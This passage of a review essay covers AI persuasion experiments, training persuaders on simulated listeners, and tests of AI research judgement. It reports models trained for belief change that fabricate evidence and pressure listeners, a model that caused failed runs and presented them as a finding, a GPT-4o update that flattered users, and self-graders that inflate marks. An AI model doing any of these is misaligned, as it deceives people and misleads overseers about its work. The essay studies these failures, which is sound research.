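The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Even without its advantage in volume, the AI argued as well as some of the best debaters in the world did after a day of coaching.

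In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers whose firm had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by more than three times as much as one with a canvasser. The AI's lead was clear, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect was small and barely distinguishable from zero. In the first version of the paper, the ratio was slightly below three.

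In September 2026, about four to ten months after the conversations, the researchers invited everyone back. The changes in attitude had shrunk substantially, whether an AI or a person had caused them, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Progress since GPT-4o

Whether AI persuasion has improved since GPT-4o depends partly on which version of GPT-4o is meant, because OpenAI changed the model but kept the name. In the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The later version also beat two models that were probably much larger, GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1). GPT-4o itself had improved a good deal in seven months, though someone looking at these results in mid-2025 could reasonably have said that no other model had overtaken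 it.

The 2026 experiments included GPT-4o alongside newer models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the strongest persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by a group that included both GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Models have therefore become more persuasive since GPT-4o, but the gains depended on the developer, and OpenAI's models seem to have improved little. In mathematics, by contrast, AI went from solving olympiad problems in July 2024 to producing a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The commenter was right that persuasion had improved much more slowly than tasks with checkable answers, but wrong that it had stopped improving.

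Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers instructed the models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and found that telling a model to argue using information made some models more persuasive and others less. It reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13. The 2026 comparison with experts used this kind of instruction, so it may have understated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be.

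Chen and colleagues also compared models with real campaign advertisements. In their first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that took the same side. A parallel test used arguments against a higher minimum wage, but its estimate for the advertisement was adapted from an earlier study. The figures are the percentage-point increases that the advertisement and the chatbot each produced in the share of people who took the side it argued for.

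| Persuader | College tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The researchers had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion in a similar earlier study with Claude 3.5, a model from 2024. They conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their own ranking casts some doubt on this, because Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall even though it had roughly doubled the previous score on a difficult test of expert knowledge. A chatbot conversation also takes longer than a one-minute video, so the comparison measures the format as well as the persuader.

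The commenter also argued that AI persuasion may have got worse because people have learned to recognise AI text and ignore it. Experiments suggest the opposite, at least once a conversation has begun. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a chatbot's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. However, the commenter was thinking of unsolicited messages, which people can delete without reading, whereas participants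 in experiments are paid to take part in the conversation.

### Training or transfer

None of this explains how the models became persuasive. The researchers who tested Claude and GPT-5.4 against debaters had not trained them to persuade, and the developers keep most of their training methods secret. The evidence suggests that much of the skill came from something other than training to persuade.

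The clearest sign is the effect of model size. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary chat examples that weren't specifically about persuasion. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added about 1.8 points of persuasiveness. That is a small gain for so much more computing power, but nobody had to score any attempts at persuasion to get it. The commenter was therefore also wrong to say that persuasion doesn't come with pretraining.

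Post-training can affect persuasiveness more than model size does, even when it apparently has another aim. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equally large, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. OpenAI's general post-training thus increased persuasiveness more than the researchers' reward model did, and more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Outsiders can't tell what caused the improvement. OpenAI trains its models partly on people's ratings, and a model that learns to write replies people rate highly may also learn to write convincing ones. The later version also made considerably more inaccurate claims.

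How the models persuade also suggests transfer. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasiveness between AI and people was indistinguishable from zero. Under the limits on replies, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell about half as much.

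This suggests that models persuade mostly by knowing a great deal and writing it down quickly, which they learned to do for other reasons. The evidence on claims is partly correlational, and limiting length and speed also cut everything else a longer message allows, such as examples, qualifications and polite acknowledgements. But the facts probably have some effect, because in the 2025 experiments an instruction to provide information was more persuasive than seven alternatives, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

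The careful version of the claim holds up better than the strong one because its second exception covers persuasion through superior knowledge. Its premise about proxies also holds up fairly well, as the work on simulated listeners will show. Its forecast of poor social skills was partly wrong. An AI held to human length and speed tied with coached debaters, and participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings aren't independent of the outcome, because people who have just agreed with someone may like everything about them. A short text conversation also uses only some of the skills the forecast covered.

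### Practice on simulated listeners

If practising on people is expensive, a model can practise on other models. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one language model try to change the opinion of another. The listener starts with an opinion on a claim from an online debate, reads the persuader's message and then chooses one of seven positions. The program gives each position a score v, which is higher the closer the position is to the one the persuader wants. In essence, the reward is:

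reward = v(position after the message) − v(position before)

If the seven positions are scored 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, a message that moves the listener two steps in the right direction gets a reward of 0.33, and one that moves the listener a step in the wrong direction gets −0.17. Training changes only the persuader, so the listener works much like a reward model, except that the reward comes from the change in its position instead of a grade it gives.

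After reinforcement learning on this reward, a model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Its gains carried over to listeners built on other models, so it had learned more than the quirks of the listener it trained with. Cheng and You checked their listener by showing transcripts to 45 people, who judged its changes of opinion mostly reasonable in direction and size. This shows the listener was plausible, but Cheng and You didn't test whether the model could change those people's own minds.

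As in theorem proving, a reward that arrives only at the end does not show which step helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) solve this by giving the persuader feedback on every message. After each turn, they derive three measures of a simulated listener's attitude from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, without adding anything to the conversation. Their method won the listener's full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best alternative form of the training and 25.8% for the best model without the training. A simulated listener can therefore provide more detailed feedback than a person, who would have to be asked for an opinion after every sentence.

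But a model trained this way may not learn what works on people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward depended only on how far the listener's belief shifted. Against a stubborn listener, training raised the shift from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.86 for a smaller one. The models did this largely by making things up. On cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, they went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also became pushy, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

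A simulated listener that can't look anything up has little defence against invented evidence, so a model can easily earn the reward by lying. Lying might not work as well on people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instructions increased its inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If people resist fabrication better than simulated listeners do, some of the apparent improvement would disappear in real conversations, but the model would still be dishonest.

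Simulated listeners may also be too easy to persuade. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) introduces listeners with more detailed life experiences, based on ideas from psychology and linguistics. With one underlying model, the strongest persuasion method succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three earlier sets of simulated listeners, but only 37% of the time on the new ones. The new listeners provide a more useful signal, since a persuader can learn little from listeners it almost always persuades, but being harder to persuade doesn't make them realistic.

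All these scores come from models, and there is some evidence that models judge persuasiveness badly. Cheng and You cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which models' ratings of arguments' persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgements. The premise that proxies for human listeners are poor has therefore not been refuted. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model on simulated listeners and comparing its effect on several thousand people with that of a copy without this training. The experiments with real participants show that this is affordable.

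The reward model from the 2025 experiments was a kind of simulated listener that had learned from real people's changes of opinion. As a compromise, a developer could let a persuader practise against such a model and regularly collect new human conversations to correct it, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots.

### Feedback from use

Companies with many users can collect feedback from how people respond to their products, without hiring participants. The best-documented case is advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by researchers at Meta, describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers trained a reward model on the performance of earlier advertisements, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week trial on Facebook, its advertisements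 received 6.7% more clicks per view than those from a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements.

Clicks are an objective metric from real people, and Facebook collects enormous numbers of them at no extra cost. They are still a proxy, because someone may click out of curiosity and buy nothing, and a model trained on clicks could learn to write misleading teasers. The commenter had ruled out social media metrics for much the same reason, and was right that they don't measure changes of belief. But getting people to click is a large part of what advertisers want from persuasion.

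Records of changed minds also exist. One of the collections that Cheng and You used comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit the replies that change their minds. Others in the discussion of superpersuasion suggested that AI companies could search their chat logs for users who write something like "You convinced me". Both sources over-represent people who were willing to be persuaded, and a user who claims to be convinced may only be being polite. But both sources are large, and they reflect people's beliefs much more closely than clicks do.

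Rewarding a model for persuasiveness was not a new idea either. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mentions a system from 2022, two years before GPT-4o, in which Mishra and colleagues made persuasion one of five parts of the reward. They used models with at most 500 million parameters.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the comparison with debaters, evidently considers such data usable for training. It withholds most of the transcripts from that study, both because they often contain personal information and because someone could use transcripts marked with their effect on the listener to train persuasive models.

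### Meanings of "superhuman persuasion"

The experiments with debaters support the claim that leading AI models are better than experts at changing strangers' opinions in short text conversations. People often mean something much stronger by "superhuman persuasion", and their definitions vary.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes four levels of persuasive ability: the typical person, the typical professional, the best humans, and superhuman. Its examples of the best humans include Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and top comedians. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, creating new ideologies and deceiving people. By this standard, a world champion debater typing to a stranger is not the best that humans can do. Debaters train mainly to win over judges, and canvassers normally talk to people rather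 than type. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better by voice or in person, and that AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

"Superhuman persuader" can also mean one that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and the evidence is far from showing that AI can do this. Among participants who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This is a striking result for a 15-minute conversation, but most of these participants remained unconvinced on questions where they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

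Someone on the forum argued that great salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each have an extraordinary effect on some people, and that most people are probably susceptible to one of them. By this argument, a system that could imitate all of them and choose the right one for each listener would be more persuasive than any human who has ever lived. So far, information about the listener has helped with that choice much less than this argument requires. It never added more than about one point in the 2025 experiments. An earlier and much smaller study by Salvi and colleagues, with 900 participants, found a considerably larger benefit. Neither the experiments nor the earlier study tested a system that had interacted with the same person for months.

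Some people also count blackmail, bribery and deception as superpersuasion, which makes it easier to achieve. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) separates persuasion from manipulation because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. By that definition, a model that wins with invented evidence has not become more persuasive, even if its score for belief change has risen. The distinction matters for training because a model rewarded for changing minds gets the same reward whether it uses reasons or tricks.

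*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that success in experiments hasn't led to influence in the world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as powerful as the experiments suggest, their effects should be visible by now, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a reasonable point against the more dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the skill itself, because an AI can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Participants in the experiments were paid to hold conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and most people give a political campaign far less attention than that. Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to see.

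However, people choose to spend a lot of time with chatbots. In Hackenburg and colleagues' research, participants mostly had one conversation on each question, and the effect faded within months. The researchers say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

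## Judgement, writing and research ideas, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a research question was worth asking. The answer may take years to arrive, and experts may still disagree about how much it matters. People now apply the lack-of-feedback argument mostly to skills like choosing research questions. They usually claim only that AI will improve at these skills more slowly than at mathematics and programming, not that it can't learn them.

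### From "cannot" to "slower"

In July 2025, Wei proposed a milder version of the claim, that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions to a problem and builds on the ones that score best. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any answer almost instantly, and a slightly smaller hexagon gets a slightly better score, so even an imperfect answer provides useful feedback. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind "in the next few years". Wei gave no date for tasks that are hard to verify, and predicted only that AI would be much better at the verifiable ones.

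In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) says that the best way to predict whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was to ask whether someone could write down its rules. For AI, he thinks the best question is whether it can practise the job. It can if the task is "resettable" (the AI can start again), "efficient" (it can make many attempts) and "rewardable" (an automatic process can score each one). Other skills have to come from generalisation, with "fingers crossed", or from imitation, which he considers weaker. He therefore expected creative and strategic work to lag. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy now thinks that AI will eventually be able to automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which this happens.

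In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had been so slow to learn to operate websites and ordinary software. Progress had been much slower than in programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop. Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare what they do, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Karpathy's first two conditions already cover most of this, but Patel's example shows that failing to meet them can hold back a skill even when success is easy to check.

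Repeated attempts help separate good decisions from luck. Suppose that 10% of new businesses succeed, and that a certain decision would raise the figure to 12%. Detecting this difference with reasonable confidence would require about 4,000 businesses that made the decision and 4,000 that didn't. A developer can run that many attempts at a programming task, but nobody can start 8,000 otherwise identical businesses and wait several years for the results.

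Human founders learn from far fewer attempts than that, which is why Patel attributes the problem partly to how inefficiently models learn during training. If models learned more from each attempt, repetition would matter less. Patel also expects AI to get good enough at programming to build realistic copies of websites for agents to practise on. Nobody can build a comparable copy of an election or a court case. AI developers are betting that skills from simulated tasks will carry over to real ones like these anyway, which Patel calls an open empirical question.

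### Where judgement lags

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined four measures of what models can do. Progress on three of them sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared, and reasoning models improved on those three roughly two to three times as fast as other models. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress on skills that are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

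The fourth measure, from WeirdML, complicates this explanation. On this benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A computer scores these tasks too, but progress on them did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models to work under such limits, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. According to Dubach, Karpathy similarly says that models excel at whatever developers included in their reinforcement learning and struggle elsewhere. Some skills may therefore lag because developers have neglected them, even though feedback was available.

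In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of skill for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For tasks with checkable answers, they estimated how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They still seemed to lag behind experts at work that requires judgement and lacks clear, fast feedback.

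Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes the second task slightly differently, as rating critiques of philosophical arguments.

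The same news summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the statement that no design was useful, but both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, or if a researcher would still have to rework the "borderline" designs. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

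OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The employees' tasks are both less verifiable and harder, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the worse results.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, to avoid artificial tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The usual benchmarks evidently miss something that matters in this work. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

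*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, in which poor judgement spoiled competent work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. In general, models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on tasks that involved judgement or picking up a style from examples.

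The result that no model passed any task is less discouraging than it sounds, partly because a model can improve a great deal while still failing nearly every task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. A model that meets 65% of requirements will complete the whole task about 1% of the time, one that meets 82% will do so 14% of the time, and one that meets 95% will do so 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier ones first, in which case the last few percentage points will take longer to gain than the earlier ones did.

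The other reason is that Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered, so its results will tend to show models failing every remaining task. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Judging other people's proposals

Good research judgement includes recognising promising proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. A model wrote all the proposals, so a preference for human or AI writing couldn't affect the comparison. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final set kept pairs for which researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and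 guessing would give 50%.

With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the model was worse than the researchers, but only weak evidence that it was better than chance. The test also leaves out the proposals that researchers found hardest to judge, because there would have been no reliable verdict to compare the model's with.

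The contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, yet their rankings improved the model a great deal. Experienced researchers seem to agree at least that well about selected proposals, so a usable score for this kind of judgement may be possible. The difficulty is collecting enough comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and getting that many from senior researchers who discuss their disagreements would take a lot of expensive time.

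### Improvement on the softer skills

METR's evidence is mixed, since Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI's test also suggests improvement. The best average was 65% in October and 82% in November, which would be very fast progress if the two rounds are comparable.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, up from 26% six months earlier.

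"Open-ended" here means that the person had no clear specification of the problem, though the solution may still be checkable. Anthropic's example is a software upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible. The company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days of work. Claude could check its answer by seeing whether the jobs still crashed, so Wei's rule would predict rapid progress on such a task. The success rate is also based on a Claude model's judgement of whether each session had clearly succeeded without the user having to make corrections.

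Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing research judgement. The company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. That rise is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

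Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a fair comparison between models and people, because it chose moments at which the researcher could have done better. It also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those. If half of a researcher's moves were strong and half could have been better, a model that won 20% of the time against the strong moves and 64% against the others would have the better suggestion 42% of the time. The judging is also one-sided, because the session showed where the researcher's choice led, but nobody tried the model's suggestion.

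A more basic weakness is that the claim covers only capabilities Anthropic can measure. The disputed skills are the hardest to measure, so they are the least likely to appear on the company's curves. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It suggests that research taste may be like explaining jokes, which AI was bad at for a time and then learned. That is possible, but people agree much more readily about why a joke is funny than about which research programme to fund.

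The philosopher Toby Ord's reply to Anthropic is that transfer from checkable tasks is real but smaller than the improvement on those tasks themselves, and that it may level off at a lower point. Early data can't easily distinguish this from Anthropic's view. Suppose two skills both start at 5 on a 100-point scale and follow S-shaped curves, one levelling off at L = 100 and the other at L = 50:

skill after t periods = L / (1 + (L/5 − 1) × e^(−t))

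After one period the skills are at 13 and 12, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect. After two they are at 28 and 23, and after five at 89 and 47. Someone who looked only at the first period would reasonably conclude that both skills were on the same curve. Anthropic's figures show that open-ended programming hasn't levelled off below 76%, but they provide much less information about where the choice of research goals will level off.

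### Designs and questions in political science

Hall and Myers tested two parts of research taste separately and found different results for each. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after seeing summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's former adviser. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach people more about something important.

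On design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly all models released before 2026 did worse than Snyder, and nearly all OpenAI and Anthropic models released since January 2026 did better. The older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, a comparison that can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside anyone's control create comparable groups.

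The comparison somewhat favors the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and he had to find the data and carry out the studies, whereas a model's design may turn out to be impractical. Still, models went from losing almost every time to usually winning in about three years, even though no program can check whether a research design is convincing.

Most models still lost to Snyder on the importance of the question, but the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Their overall preference for Snyder's questions could still be meaningful, because graders can favour him in general without agreeing about particular questions. If two graders each chose Snyder 70% of the time but differed at random about which of his questions to prefer, they would agree on 58% of pairs, the rate expected by chance. A general preference like this would give a model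 very little to learn from, since it would not show which of two proposed questions was better.

Hall and Myers consider two explanations. Models may not yet have learned what makes a question important, or "importance" in political science may be too vague for anyone to learn. They also suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it. If so, a model could lose the contest for a reason unrelated to skill.

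The difference between the two results suggests that agreement on standards matters more than automatic checking. Researchers in this field have fairly clear standards for a convincing design, much as mathematicians do for a proof in ordinary language, and AI has become good at both. Hall and Myers also cite an estimate by a group called P-Zero that AI's taste in choosing experiments has been doubling every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. That estimate is for AI research, where an experiment often gives a numerical result within days.

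### Turning judgement into a reward

If agreement is what matters, developers may be able to create a score by breaking a vague judgement into smaller questions that people would answer the same way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, does this with a separate checklist for each question. A language model acts as the grader and decides which items an answer satisfies. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of items that it satisfies:

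reward = (sum of weights of satisfied items) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and the checklist has four items:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Doesn't recommend aspirin | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the dose of medicine depends on the child's weight | 3 | No | Yes |
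| Advises giving fluids | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 11/14 = 0.79 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Reinforcement learning makes answers like A more likely. With only an overall mark, B might not have lost credit for leaving out the warning signs, especially if it was well written. But if answer A included an invented statistic about fevers, its reward would still be 0.79, because none of the four checklist items covers made-up facts.

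Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The questions have no single right answer, but training on checklists gave a relative improvement of up to about 30% over training on a single overall mark from an AI grader. However, an AI grader also marks HealthBench against checklists, so the training closely resembled the test. The result does not show how much better patients would fare with the trained model's advice.

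For research, a developer can sometimes choose a problem whose outcome is a number. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the agents closed:

gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a result of 70% closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

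This shows that AI can have useful research ideas when it can test them against a good score. But people had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success, which is the judgement that is hardest to score. The method the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so even this score was an imperfect proxy for what the researchers wanted.

Patel describes a technique called on-policy self-distillation, which might work without any score for the outcome. Suppose a model has spent a week on a project and its working memory contains everything that happened, including its mistakes. This copy acts as the teacher. A fresh copy without those memories attempts similar work, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each next word closer to the teacher's. The fresh copy therefore gets feedback on every word rather than one reward at the end. If the project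 showed that a certain database was unreliable, for instance, the fresh copy would become more likely to check the database before using it.

The technique depends on the teacher having learned the right lessons. A model that mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's test, would pass on the mistake. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs-up, and the underlying model would then absorb what the AI had learned. The thumbs-up would filter out some failures, but an update to GPT-4o that gave too much weight to users' approval made the model flatter them.

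### Graders that prefer AI writing

Checklists and overall marks both usually rely on an AI grader, since people are too slow to read every attempt. Researchers at Meta reported in September 2026 that AI graders preferred AI-written sections of scientific papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Some of the AI sections may have been better, but Hong found at Epoch AI that models also preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standards.

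A grader's consistent preference for AI writing is much worse for training than ordinary disagreement. Much of the disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors cancelled out, but collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a consistent preference. A model trained on such a grader's verdicts would get better at producing the style the grader likes, and its scores would keep rising, as they did in the experiments on over-optimised reward models. The damage could be considerable for writing, because style is a large part of the quality people want.

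Another problem is that a model grading its own attempts during training can raise its scores either by doing better work or by marking more generously, and generous marking is easier to learn. A developer who watches only the scores will then mistake inflated marks for progress. DeepSeek's separately trained verifier limited this problem for mathematical proofs, but it depended on mathematicians agreeing about which proofs were valid, and Hall and Myers's graders had no such agreement about research questions.

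Meta's researchers also propose a remedy for their graders' bias, but they tested it against human judgement only on a small scale. It would take a much larger comparison with experts to show that a model trained on the corrected scores writes better papers, and not just papers that a different set of AI graders rates highly.

### What would refute the claim

Wei and Karpathy claim that AI will master easily checked skills first. This has held up so far, because models match skilled people at many programming tasks but still trail experts in most tests of judgement. Refuting it would require AI to reach expert level in several skills that are hard to check before it does so in comparable skills that are easy to check.

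Patel's version is bolder and easier to test. It predicts that models will struggle to make much progress in any domain for which nobody can build a repeatable training task. Patel set no deadline for this, but the end of 2027 would be a reasonable one. It is the date of Patel's own forecast about learning on the job, and it gives the two kinds of skill time to move apart. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continues to hold, models will by then complete half of all checkable tasks that take a skilled person about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. The existing tests suggest what a refutation would look like:

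| Skill | Result in 2026 | Result by the end of 2027 that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests of AI | METR's researchers considered no design useful | They find models' designs useful as often as their colleagues' |
| Judging research proposals | 60% agreement with researchers | At least 77%, on a larger set of new pairs |
| Epoch AI's open-ended tasks | No model met the staff standard | A model meets it on most of the 2026 tasks, including any that Epoch AI later removes |
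| Choosing research questions | Graders mostly preferred Snyder's | Experts who agree with one another prefer the models' questions |

People would have to do the grading because of how AI graders treat AI writing. How the models acquired the skill would also matter. If a developer paid researchers for many thousands of comparisons and trained a model on them, success would show that a usable score could exist after all, but it would not refute Patel's claim, because the model would still have needed a score. The claim would be refuted if the skill transferred from programming and mathematics.

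Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, provided a later and easier test when he tried to automate his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, but Ho forecast that it would succeed at at least one by the end of the decade. A single success would be weak evidence about judgement if the task had a clear answer.

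## Which premise failed, and how much the record can prove

The lack-of-feedback argument depends on two premises: that a skill improves only when training optimises a score for it, and that no usable score exists. For each field, the table gives the main claim, the premise that failed and how long it took to fail.

| Field | Claim and strength | Meaning of "no feedback" | Premise that failed | What supplied the signal | Years from claim to refutation | Verdict |
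|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | No learner without built-in grammar can acquire a language from correct examples alone ("cannot") | Nobody points out wrong sentences | Second | Predicting the next word | Up to 53 | Failed (in part, for a child-sized amount of text) |
| Dialogue | Nobody has shown real reinforcement learning in an open domain at scale ("not yet") | People can judge replies, but nobody can write the rule | Second, in part | Human comparisons | About 1, on a broad reading | Still standing on a strict reading, failed in part on a broad one |
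| Theorem proving | Naive reinforcement learning is unlikely to work ("not this way") | The checker gives no credit for near misses | Neither, for the claim as written | Problems of graded difficulty | None so far | Still standing |
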